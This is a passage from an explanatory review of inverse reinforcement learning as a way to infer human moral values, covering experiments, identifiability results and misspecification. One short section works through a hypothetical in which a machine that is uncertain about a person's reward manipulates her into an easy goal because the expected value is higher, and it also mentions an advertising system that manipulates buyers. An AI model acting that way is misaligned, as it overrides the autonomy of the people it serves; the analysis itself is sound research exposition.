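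An average is not in itself a moral standard either. Putting an onion on the bridge may not always have expressed a value. Oliveira and colleagues did not measure what participants believed or intended, so a player may have wanted to be fair or just been curious about the green square. The stakes were also low, because participants received $2 however many soups they delivered and lost only points by helping. The researchers acknowledge that the low stakes may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and that real decisions about helping seldom offer a single, clearly marked way to help.

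### Does the reward carry over to new situations?

Reproducing these averages does not require inferring a reward. Oliveira and colleagues grant that supervised learning, which would train an agent to copy the recorded choices directly, would also reproduce each group's average behaviour. A program that put a random 16% of its onions on the bridge would match the overall rate for all participants. The case for IRL in this experiment depends on whether the inferred reward function still works when the situation changes.

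The researchers first tested the agents in six new kitchens, with no further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more steps in two, and about the same number in one. The agent trained on Latino participants had the higher sharing ratio in every kitchen, so the order of the groups was stable under the inferred rewards. Both agents had relatively high ratios where helping was quick, so their rewards seem to take some account of how many steps it requires. But the researchers compared the agents only with each other, not with people playing in the new kitchens, so we don't know whether real players would have helped as much.

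In the second, more ambitious test, "keep or donate", an agent starts with 5 units of money and a poorer agent starts with 2. At every step, each loses 1 unit with a probability of 0.8 or 2 units with a probability of 0.2. From time to time the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units, while the poorer one receives 2. At each step the first agent decides whether to keep its money or donate 1 unit. On average it earns about 1.25 units per step and loses 1.2, so it barely breaks even. The poorer agent earns an average of 0.25 per step and soon runs out without help.

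The researchers matched onions to savings by hand, turning "onions in pot" into "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" into "other agent has the resource". They kept the values of 1 for the first and 0.08 or 0.27 for the second, and added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

With these rewards, the agent based on Latino participants donated more often than the one based on White participants. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. A rough calculation explains why. Suppose that a donated unit keeps the poorer agent solvent for one extra step, and that a donor who later needs that unit spends one extra step with no money. Giving then adds 0.08 to the reward of the agent based on White participants and 0.27 to that of the agent based on Latino participants. A later shortage reduces the donor's reward by 2, because the donor loses the reward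 for having money and incurs the penalty that the researchers added. Ignoring discounting, the agent based on White participants should donate only if the chance of a shortage is below 4%, and the one based on Latino participants only if it is below 13.5%. Without the penalty, these limits would double.

A larger reward for the other agent's solvency was therefore almost bound to produce more donations. The inferred numbers led to sensible conduct under new rules, but the test was unlikely to reveal errors in them. Finding such errors would require people to play the donation game too, which Oliveira and colleagues recommend as a next step. They also cite the anthropologist Lee Cronk, who found that Maasai men played a standard trust game differently when he framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If a change of description can alter what people do with the same money, a weight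 inferred from what they do with onions may be a poor guide to how they donate.

### Earlier work with simulated demonstrators

Most other researchers have avoided the problem of not knowing what people value by using artificial demonstrators. They write a reward function, create an agent that pursues it, and check whether the learner can recover that function or reproduce the agent's behaviour.

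In an early example from 2019, Noothigattu and colleagues studied policy orchestration using the arcade game Pac-Man. Eating ghosts normally earns points, but the agent was supposed to learn that eating them was wrong. In *MORAL*, Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022) describe the method as using IRL to obtain ethical behaviour, then switching between ethical actions and actions that maximise the ordinary reward. A person had to set the balance between the two. Oliveira and colleagues note that the agent did not learn from human data.

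Peschl and colleagues wanted the learner to find that balance itself. Their method, also called MORAL, first infers a separate reward function from each demonstrator with adversarial IRL. An expert then compares pairs of behaviours, and the method uses these choices to weight the reward functions. One test placed six lost people and a fire extinguisher on a 6 × 6 grid. The agent was given a reward for standing at the extinguisher, but had to learn the norm of helping people from 50 demonstrations by another agent, which had been trained to save as many people as possible. The expert's choices came from a fixed rule that picked whichever behaviour saved more people and broke ties by the time spent at the extinguisher.

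After 25 answers, the agent saved 5.76 of the six people on average and spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A method that learned from comparisons alone needed 1,000 answers to save 5.62 people, and it spent about 12 steps at the extinguisher. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since MORAL also had the demonstrations and the ready-made reward, but it suggests that demonstrations can greatly reduce how many questions a person has to answer.

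In a second test, one demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned dirty tiles, but both avoided stepping on vases. Peschl and colleagues then answered every question in favour of breaking more vases. The agent broke fewer as training went on, because neither of the reward functions it could combine rewarded breaking them. This protection against a malicious user is appealing, but it works only if every demonstrator avoids the harmful behaviour. If both had broken vases, the agent would presumably have kept breaking them even when the answers favoured avoiding them.

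Peschl and colleagues also report a finding that weakens the argument for transfer. When they trained agents from scratch on the rewards from adversarial IRL, performance fell. They took this as a sign that the inferred rewards were entangled with the situations the original policy tended to visit. The split between *g* and *h* in adversarial IRL is meant to prevent this, but apparently didn't work well enough here. They also acknowledge that all their experiments were simulations and that real people would be less consistent. When they replaced 10% of the answers with random ones, the agent matched the intended priorities much less closely.

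### Recovering a whole value system

*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a more detailed target. Its learner must infer what each value means in a particular setting, and then how much weight an agent gives it.

One of its examples compares two car routes. The first scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, since it is quick but burns a lot of fuel in city traffic. The second, a motorway route, scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the first route is worth 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the second 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4. She takes the second route even though it is worse on the value she cares about most. An observer who assumed that people always put their top value first would wrongly conclude that she cares more about sustainability.

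The learner finds out what each value means from comparisons, because demonstrations of the best behaviour carry too little information. If somebody always chooses *a* over *b* and *c*, their choices don't reveal which of *b* and *c* they would prefer. The comparisons are also graded. For sustainability, the teacher would give the first route a score of

$$\frac{e^{-2.0}}{e^{-2.0} + e^{-1.2}} \approx 0.31$$

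where 0.5 would mean that the routes were equally sustainable. Since ln(0.31/0.69) is about −0.8, the score reveals how much worse the first route is as well as which is worse. A human teacher could hardly supply such exact scores. The researchers suggest asking people to rate each option on a scale and converting their ratings.

Two simulations tested the approach. In Firefighters, an agent deals with a fire in a tall building and may value professionalism, which means following good practice, or proximity, which means doing everything possible to save lives. Evacuating people from an intense fire without knowing the state of the building scores well on proximity but can score badly on professionalism. In Roadworld, drivers on a network of 714 road segments care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

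For the first task, the researchers checked whether the learned meanings ranked 1,000 random pairs of behaviours as the true ones did, under several weightings of the values. The rankings agreed in over 98% of cases in Firefighters and 100% in Roadworld. The Roadworld result is less impressive because the learner's inputs were fuel use, a comfort cost and travel time, the same quantities the researchers had used to define the three values. Firefighters was a fairer test because its rewards followed rules that depended on the context.

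For the second task, the learner used maximum entropy deep IRL to infer each agent's weights from behaviour. In Firefighters, it recovered all six sets of weights tested almost exactly. For one agent with weights of 0.2 for professionalism and 0.8 for proximity, it inferred 0.201 and 0.800. Professionalism and proximity often favour different actions, so changing the weights visibly changes what an agent does.

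In Roadworld, the learner reproduced the drivers' behaviour perfectly, apart from ties between equally good routes, but it didn't always find their weights. The table shows five of the ten drivers reported in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency in that order. The last column gives the share of random pairs of routes that the true and learned weights ranked the same way.

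| True weights | Learned weights | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.41, 0.02, 0.57 | 98.1% |

The driver in the second row doesn't care about sustainability, yet the learner gave it 15% of the total weight. Driving on the fast roads in this network also uses less fuel, so a driver who only wants to arrive early chooses much the same routes as one who wants to protect the environment. Several sets of weights can explain these routes, and observing more driving on the same roads would not show which set is correct.

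The researchers only require the learned weights to rank the options as the driver would, so they don't count this as a failure. By that criterion the results are good. But someone who wanted to know what the driver values would also consult the weights, and the researchers present this readability as an advantage of their approach. The 95% agreement in the second row also points to a practical problem. The true and learned weights gave the same best routes but ranked some of the inferior ones differently, and a driver might have to choose among those if a road closed. The rankings could differ more in a city where the fastest roads used the most fuel.

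Both simulations were also easier to learn from than real people would be. The agents chose only according to their values, except to break ties. They combined those values in a weighted sum, as the learner assumed, and all understood each value in the same way. In Firefighters, the researchers generated the agents' imperfect choices with the same procedure that the learner used to predict them. The learner also didn't have to rely on a limited set of demonstrations. The researchers used the agents' complete policies to calculate how often each agent would take each action in each state, which is like observing someone for an unlimited time. They report that they have tested a similar approach on real data about one-off choices, but not yet on real sequences of decisions.

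### How researchers usually test moral learning

These experiments are fairly typical of the field. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed papers published before January 2024 that used reinforcement learning to produce ethical behaviour. Only seven of the categorised papers used IRL or a variant of it. Across the whole review, most papers did not state which ethical theory they relied on, and few research teams used the same test. The teams generally compared their systems with baselines that did not represent ethics at all, so it is hard to tell whether one method works better than another.

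Many tests took place in a *gridworld*, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves. Some of these boards had forbidden squares. In one series of papers, an agent found rubbish in its path and had to put it in a bin instead of throwing it at other agents. Vishwanath and colleagues doubted that some of the examples were about ethics at all. Of the seven IRL papers, one was about a robot chef that learned which meals its owner would like, and another included a version of Tetris in which people had preferences about where the colours went.

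That complaint raises a difficulty for IRL. The mathematics is the same whether a weight stands for a dislike of blue blocks or a dislike of hurting people, so success in finding one is some evidence that the algorithm can find the other. But tastes in food or colour are unlikely to involve duties, promises or a person's belief that they acted wrongly, so a method could do very well on them without meeting any of the problems that make moral behaviour hard to interpret.

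### Tests with a known answer and tests without one

When researchers write the true reward themselves, they can compare it with what the learner infers, which is how they found the Roadworld error. If the drivers had been real, an observer would have seen a perfect match with their routes and might well have concluded that the second driver cared about the environment. Such tests are limited because the demonstrators are only as complicated as the researchers make them. The near-exact weights in Firefighters show that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold, but they are not evidence that the assumptions hold for people.

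Because researchers can't observe the true reward of a participant in the onion game, they can test an inferred reward only by checking whether it predicts what people do next, preferably in a different setting from the one where they were first observed. The taxi study ran a simpler test by predicting trips that it had held back from training. A harder test would use rewards inferred from the onion game to predict how participants play the donation game. If those predictions failed, the cause would be difficult to identify. The fault might lie in the hand-picked features, the assumption about how people make mistakes, or the step from onions to money. Participants might also have no single weight for helping others that applies in both games.

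Researchers could combine the two kinds of test by paying participants according to a published formula, for instance one that rewards them for the other chef's soups as well as their own. The researchers would then know roughly what the true reward was, while the choices and mistakes would still be human. This could show how well the learner works on real people's behaviour, but the payments would partly replace the moral motives the learner was meant to detect.

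## Can behaviour alone settle what a person values?

In the Roadworld simulation, watching more driving on the same roads would not have shown which weights were correct. This is a problem of *identifiability*, or whether unlimited data of the same kind could single out one reward function. In inverse reinforcement learning it generally can't, for two reasons. Many different reward functions would lead a perfectly rational person to behave in the same way. And if the person may be irrational, any reward function can fit their behaviour, given suitable assumptions about their mistakes. The first ambiguity is often harmless, but the second could lead a machine to do the opposite of what someone wants.

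### Different rewards, same best behaviour

A reward of zero everywhere fits any record of behaviour, and Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of further observations can rule it out. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, also makes no difference to behaviour. Someone with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states acts exactly like someone with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh consider this difference superficial, like counting money in dollars or in cents. That seems right for one person, but it is less clearly right when a machine has to weigh one person's preferences against another's, because their choices don't reveal whether one of them cares twice as much about everything.

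*Potential shaping* is a less obvious way to change a reward function without changing the best behaviour. Choose any number Φ(*s*), called a potential, for each state *s*. Then change the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* and arriving in state *s′*:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a woman sees a wallet on the pavement. She can walk past or pick it up, and if she picks it up, she can hand it in or keep it. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let the potential be −20 when she is holding the wallet and 0 in every other state.

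| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk past | 0 | 0 |
| Pick it up | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × (−20) − 0 = −18 |
| Hand it in | 10 | 10 + 0 + 20 = 30 |
| Keep it | 2 | 2 + 0 + 20 = 22 |

The second step's reward is multiplied by 0.9, so picking up the wallet and handing it in is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original rewards and −18 + 0.9 × 30 = 9 under the shaped ones. Picking it up and keeping it is worth 1.8 under both, and walking past is worth 0 under both. She should hand the wallet in either way, but the original rewards describe someone who doesn't mind stopping and is hardly tempted to keep the wallet, while the shaped ones describe someone who hates stopping and would get a lot out of keeping it, though still less than out of handing it in.

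The totals match because the discounted potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it. Only the starting state's potential remains, and that is the same for every plan. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged whatever the probabilities of moving between states. Watching someone make mistakes doesn't reveal the shaping either, at least if they follow the Boltzmann rule. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), and the rule depends only on the differences between those values.

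Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, count how much information about rewards is missing from behaviour. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, a reward function on states and actions contains *nk* numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state must add up to 1, so a complete policy supplies only *n*(*k* − 1) independent numbers. That leaves *n* unknowns, one for each state. The coin example had one state and two actions, so the data could reveal the difference between the rewards for giving and keeping, but not either reward separately.

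Cao and colleagues also proved that, for a person who follows the maximum causal entropy model, those unknowns are the values of the states. For any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour. An observer therefore can't use behaviour alone to separate the reward the woman gets now from the reward she expects later, and so can't tell whether she dislikes picking up a wallet or cares about what happens to it.

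### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity is harmless if the machine only has to act in the environment where it observed the person. Skalse and Abate proved that under both Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, all the reward functions that fit a complete policy rank every policy in the same order. A machine could use any of them and make the same decisions, provided the person's choices follow the assumed model.

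The guarantee is weaker if the learner assumes that the person always acts optimally. Skalse and Abate showed that optimal behaviour generally doesn't determine how a person ranks suboptimal policies, except in special cases such as a single state with only two actions. A person's behaviour therefore reveals more about her preferences if she makes Boltzmann-style mistakes than if she always acts optimally.

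These guarantees no longer hold when a machine uses the reward elsewhere, which was the main reason for inferring a reward. Suppose designers give a robot one of the two wallet reward functions but set its discount rate at 0.5. Under the original rewards, picking up the wallet and handing it in is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the robot does it. Under the shaped rewards, it is worth −18 + 0.5 × 30 = −3, so the robot walks past.

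Another problem arises when the probabilities change. A doctor might prescribe a medicine that cures 90% of patients and harms 10%. Her choices imply that prescribing is worth 1 more than doing nothing, which we can set at 0. Perhaps a cure is worth 2 to her and a harm −8, since 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. Or perhaps each outcome is worth 1 because she likes to prescribe something. Skalse and Abate call the change from one description to the other *S′-redistribution*, because it moves reward between the possible next states without changing the average. Both descriptions give prescribing this medicine a value of 1, but for a medicine that harms half the patients and cures the other half, the first gives a value of −3 and the second still gives 1.

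Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1. They proved that if the transition probabilities change even slightly in a single state, some of the reward functions that fit the same behaviour are at distance 1 from each other in the new environment. The same is true of any change in the discount rate, however small, unless the person's actions never affect what happens next.

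The doctor example shows how a tiny change can have this effect. A cure might be worth 101 to her and a harm −899, which again averages 1. If the chance of harm rises from 10% to 11%, prescribing is worth −9. The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that transfer will usually fail. This example needs extreme rewards, which a designer could exclude with a cap or make improbable with a prior. But no sensible cap would exclude both of the milder descriptions of the doctor, and they lead to different conclusions about the second medicine.

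### Watching people in more than one environment

An obvious remedy is to observe how often the doctor prescribes the second medicine too. With β at 1, she prescribes it about 5% of the time if a cure is worth 2 and a harm −8, but 73% of the time if each is worth 1. If she prescribes the first medicine 73% of the time and the second 5% of the time, those rates give two equations for the two unknown values, and the only solution is approximately 2 for a cure and −8 for a harm.

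Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour driven by the same reward function under two discount rates, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies that function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains what "sufficiently different" means in terms of shaping. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same false one, observing behaviour in both environments can't rule out the false reward.

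Amin and Singh let the learner choose the environments. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also like square *y*, which lies on some of the shortest paths. The learner can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* when that takes four steps or fewer and *x* is at least 11 steps away, then *y* must be worth something to it, and the distances indicate how much.

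They also worked out what an experimenter with complete control could learn:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states, and use the winners and losers to find its best and worst states.
2. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best state and the worst.
3. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If this happens when the gamble has a 30% chance of the worst state, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

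The experimenter can test many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. Relying on a single maze worked badly in simulations with 10 × 10 mazes. One square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1, but the best single-maze method that Amin and Singh found was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

These results show that ambiguity about a rational person's reward can be resolved, but they are hard to use for learning moral objectives. Amin and Singh consider complete control unrealistic, and an experimenter can't offer a mother a gamble between her child's rescue and death. Researchers could instead rely on natural variation, such as doctors prescribing medicines with different risks, but they would have to assume that a doctor's reward function stays the same from one case to the next. The onion game and the Maasai trust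 game suggest that this assumption may often fail.

Researchers can also combine observations of several people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which this identifies the reward up to a constant, and a milder condition under which the learner can still act well in unfamiliar environments. All the experts must be maximising the same reward. That is plausible for simulated robots moving on surfaces with different friction, but researchers often want to learn how people's values differ.

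Assistance games don't remove the need for varied tasks either. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that teaching a robot in a single environment isn't enough to identify the human's reward function, and suggests combining this teaching with observation across several tasks.

### Any reward can fit if mistakes are possible

All the results so far assume that the learner knows how the person turns preferences into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is the reward function and *p* is the planner, their name for the behavioural model. The planner maps a reward function to a policy, so it contains all the person's rationality, biases and bad habits. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if *p*(*R*)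 = π.

We see only a person's policy, which is how they behave, and have to infer both their reward function and the planner that turns it into behaviour. This is a little like knowing that two numbers multiply to make 12 and having to work out both. Mindermann and Armstrong's first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

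The 73 coins given and 27 kept can illustrate this. Each row of the table fits the data:

| Behavioural model | Reward function | What a machine serving her should do |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the better action (β = 1) | Giving is worth 1 more than keeping | Help her give more |
| Usually picks the worse action (β = −1) | Keeping is worth 1 more than giving | Stop her giving |
| Gives 73% of the time whatever she wants | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
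| Always picks the better action | 1 for whatever she did on each occasion, 0 for the alternative | Leave every choice as it was |
| Always picks the worse action | −1 for whatever she did on each occasion, 0 for the alternative | Reverse every choice |

The explanation that the woman wants to keep her coins also fits her behaviour. The Boltzmann rule multiplies β by the reward gap, and (−1) × (−1) equals 1 × 1, so it again predicts that she gives 73% of the time. The same is true for any planner *p* and reward function *R*. If (*p*, *R*) fits, then so does (−*p*, −*R*), which describes someone who wants the opposite and is as bad at getting it as the original person was good at getting what they wanted.

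Mindermann and Armstrong call the last three kinds of pair *degenerate* because they explain nothing. One puts all the information about the person into the planner, and the other two put it all into the reward.

The reward functions left by potential shaping agreed about what to do in the original environment, but the ones in these pairs disagree completely, even about the next coin. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem to show how large the resulting loss can be. A policy's *regret* is the value it loses compared with the best policy. If the machine knows nothing about the planner, then for any policy it adopts, some reward function remains possible under which the policy's regret is at least half of the worst possible.

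### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right answer

Most people would reject the explanation that the woman longs to keep her money and reliably fails. Scientists also face countless theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that this principle doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Informally, their theorem is that for any reasonable planner-reward pair that fits a person's behaviour, some degenerate pairs are simpler, and a pair with the opposite reward is about equally simple.

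They proved two parts of this, assuming a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. First, the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any compatible pair can be. Any program that describes a compatible pair also gives a description of the behaviour, by applying the planner to the reward, and a few extra lines turn a description of the behaviour into a degenerate pair. Second, simplicity can't reliably distinguish a person's reward function from its negative, because adding two minus signs to a program makes it only slightly longer.

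The remaining part is a conjecture, namely that a reasonable pair is substantially more complex than the degenerate ones. Mindermann and Armstrong support it with several arguments:

- A full account of human irrationality has to state the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to include such details.
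- People disagree about what counts as irrational. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions. Any particular account of someone's mistakes therefore contains choices that her behaviour doesn't dictate.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences for a long time without finding one that everybody accepts.

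These arguments are plausible, but someone may yet find a short and satisfactory theory of human irrationality, and simplicity might then no longer favour the degenerate pairs. The problem of the opposite reward would remain, because its proof doesn't depend on the conjecture. It is also the more alarming of the two problems when a machine acts on what it infers.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. An appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers measures that also count a program's running time, and finds that versions of the degenerate pairs still do well. Another suggestion, requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, would exclude the three standard degenerate pairs but not others that divide the information more evenly. It wouldn't exclude a negated pair either, since negating the planner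 and the reward barely changes the complexity of each.

### Why more data doesn't help

Observing the doctor with a second medicine was useful because the two candidate rewards predicted different choices. No observation can distinguish pairs that share the same complete policy. Mindermann and Armstrong start by assuming that the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, observed or not. Every compatible pair then predicts all her behaviour perfectly. If the woman gives away fewer coins in a new city, the original pair and its negative will both predict the drop.

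This also limits the results about multiple environments. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally, and Cao and colleagues assume that it follows a known form of noisy optimality. Observing the agent in varied environments narrows down the reward under either assumption, but without such an assumption it only adds more behaviour for each pair to fit.

More data can even mislead if the machine has influenced the behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of an advertising system that manipulates people into buying a product and then infers that they like it. A machine that is uncertain about a person's reward might also have an incentive to change that person. Suppose that leaving a woman alone is worth 5 by her present reward. The machine could instead manipulate her into pursuing an easy goal, which would be worth 4 by her present reward but 100 if the new goal counted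 as what she really wanted. Even if the machine assigns only a 5% probability to the new goal counting, manipulating her has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 4 = 8.8, which is more than the 5 from leaving her alone.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that to infer a person's preferences, designers must add *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the person's reward or planner that observation alone can't supply.

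In the coin example, three modest assumptions rule out every row but the first. If people are more likely to choose what they prefer, the two rows in which the woman picks the worse action drop out. If what she wants has some influence on what she does, the row with zero rewards drops out too. And if her reward depends on the circumstances and not on the particular occasion, she can't have wanted to give on Monday and keep on Tuesday when nothing relevant had changed. The standard methods already include all three assumptions, which is why they returned a sensible answer without running into the problem.

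That reply works well against the strangest pairs, but less well against explanations that a thoughtful observer would take seriously. Perhaps the woman gave most of her coins because people were watching. A designer could treat her wish to avoid embarrassment as part of her reward or as a pressure that distorts her choices, and no record of her giving will show which is right. The designer's choice has moral consequences because it determines whether the machine should help her give when nobody is looking.

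Even the assumption that people usually choose what they prefer has exceptions. If a smoker who is trying to quit gives in on 73 days out of 100, the assumption implies that she would rather smoke, though most of her friends would say she would rather not. A designer who wants the machine to reach the same conclusion as her friends needs a more detailed assumption, one that treats choices driven by craving differently from choices driven by generosity.

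Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision, not only at what she decides. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* illustrates this with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which she could do for either of two opposite motives. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

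If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. Reading the code would tell us what she values only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning. A brain has no such labels, so a neuroscientist would have to decide which activity stands for a belief and which for a desire. Brain activity is better evidence than the call alone, but interpreting it also requires assumptions.

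### How people manage to read one another

People often agree about what someone wants and when he has made a mistake. If a man puts salt in his coffee and grimaces, everyone at the table will conclude that he wanted sugar. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Mindermann and Armstrong infer from this agreement that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. They think the ideal next step would be to find a minimal set of these assumptions.

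This seems promising because a machine would only need to interpret the man roughly as other people do, without a philosophical proof of what he wanted. Designers could try to build in the shared assumptions directly or train a system on people's judgements about one another. Asking people what they want would also help a great deal in practice, but it doesn't avoid the problem. Speaking is a kind of behaviour, so a sufficiently perverse planner can explain the statement "I meant to give her the coin" as easily as it explains keeping the coin. Treating the statement as evidence requires also assuming that people are usually sincere and know what they want.

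Everyone reads the grimace the same way, but it is less clear how far such shared assumptions extend. When a woman gives a tenth of her income to her church, one neighbour may see generosity, another habit and a third social pressure, and each will infer a different reward. A machine trained on all three neighbours' judgements would have to choose between them or average them.

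## What happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong?

Inverse reinforcement learning requires an assumption about how people turn preferences into actions, and no such assumption will be completely accurate. *Misspecification* is the mismatch between the algorithm's model of behaviour and the way a person really chooses. Misjudging how reliable someone is overall is fairly harmless, but misjudging what she knew or how she weighs the future can reverse the inferred reward, even if the learner predicts her behaviour well.

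### Mistakes that look like preferences

In an essay on the subject, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who travels to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed can't conclude that she wanted a drink there, so it may infer that she likes going for walks. They also describe someone who takes a drug that most people know doesn't work. He may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. By the same reasoning, if a man gave money to a fraudulent charity, a learner that assumes he knew about the fraud could decide that he wanted to make the fraudsters rich.

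A lapse of will causes a similar problem. Standard IRL assumes that people discount the future at a constant rate, so their preference between two future rewards never changes as the rewards get closer. Real preferences often do change, which psychologists describe with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward *d* days away is worth 1/(1 + *kd*) of its face value and *k* measures impatience. If *k* is 1, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so the person prefers the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about $3.23 now and $110 in 31 days about $3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes.

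*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applies this idea to people looking for lunch. Suppose a doughnut is worth 4 to a woman, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 7.5, and *k* is 1 per step. When she is three steps from a doughnut shop and six from the café, the doughnut's discounted value is 4/4 = 1 and the meal's is 7.5/7 ≈ 1.07, so she sets off for the café. Her route passes another branch of the doughnut shop. When that branch is one step away and the café is three, the doughnut's discounted value is 4/2 = 2 and the meal's is 7.5/4 ≈ 1.88, so she goes in for a doughnut.

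Evans and colleagues call such a person *naive* because she fails to predict her own change of mind. A *sophisticated* person with the same tastes would anticipate the temptation and take a longer route to avoid it. A learner that treats all mistakes as random would tend to conclude that the naive diner likes doughnuts best, and it would become more confident each time she gave in.

Steinhardt and Evans worked through the example of Alice, a procrastinator who has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the work has a utility of −1 for her, and the learner has to infer how much she values finishing. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never, because waiting only delays the benefit, but Alice waits until the last possible day. After six days, a learner that allowed only for random mistakes assigned a very high probability to finishing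 being worth less than 1 to her. When she finally did the work, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to randomness. A second learner, which also considered hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to such a low value. The first learner could similarly infer that someone who keeps putting off an apology doesn't care about making it.

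A learner can also be wrong about what a person could have done. Suppose a canteen's menu lists lamb and a lentil curry, but the curry has always run out by the time one woman arrives. She orders lamb 20 days in a row. If the learner thinks both dishes were available and sets β to 1, it will infer a strong preference for lamb, since her orders would have a probability below 5% unless she preferred lamb by at least 1.8. It might also infer that she has no objection to eating animals. But her orders are no evidence of which dish she prefers, and observing her for longer would make the error worse.

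The options a person chooses from are her *choice set*. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) classify mistakes about the choice set. Some kinds neither help nor harm the learner on average, but others can be catastrophic, according to Skalse and Abate's summary of the results. A mistake might have little effect if, for example, the menu also listed a dish that the woman would never order. If the learner wrongly believed that this dish was available, the probabilities of the other two would hardly change.

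### Good predictions from the wrong reward

Steinhardt and Evans explain why a learner that has inferred the wrong reward will often still predict behavior well. Suppose that someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A learner that infers she enjoys boring tasks will be right on 99 days out of 100. A learner that infers her actual goal, but has a slightly wrong model of how she plans, might be wrong on two or three days and so predict less accurately than the learner with the wrong reward.

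The difference becomes obvious when a shortcut to the goal appears. The first learner predicts that she will carry on with the boring task, and an assistant that used its reward function might find her more boring tasks to do. This kind of error is often hard to see in the available data. A website may record a student reading her course notes every evening, but not her passing the exam or getting the job she was studying for.

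Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect more detailed data to favour the correct explanation, but they would not rely on it. People who study for an exam, for example, presumably read differently from people who read for fun. They compare this expectation to one in language modelling, where researchers expected models that represented grammatical structure to predict text better than simpler models that ignored it, but the simpler models did better.

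In some cases, even perfect prediction of a person's choices would not be enough to identify their values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking makes accurate predictions in a wide range of situations, including hypothetical ones, but Steinhardt and Evans would still expect a good assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. One suggestion is to give more weight to choices people make after careful reflection or after trying the alternatives, but a learner would then need a way to recognise those choices.

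### Which errors the standard models tolerate

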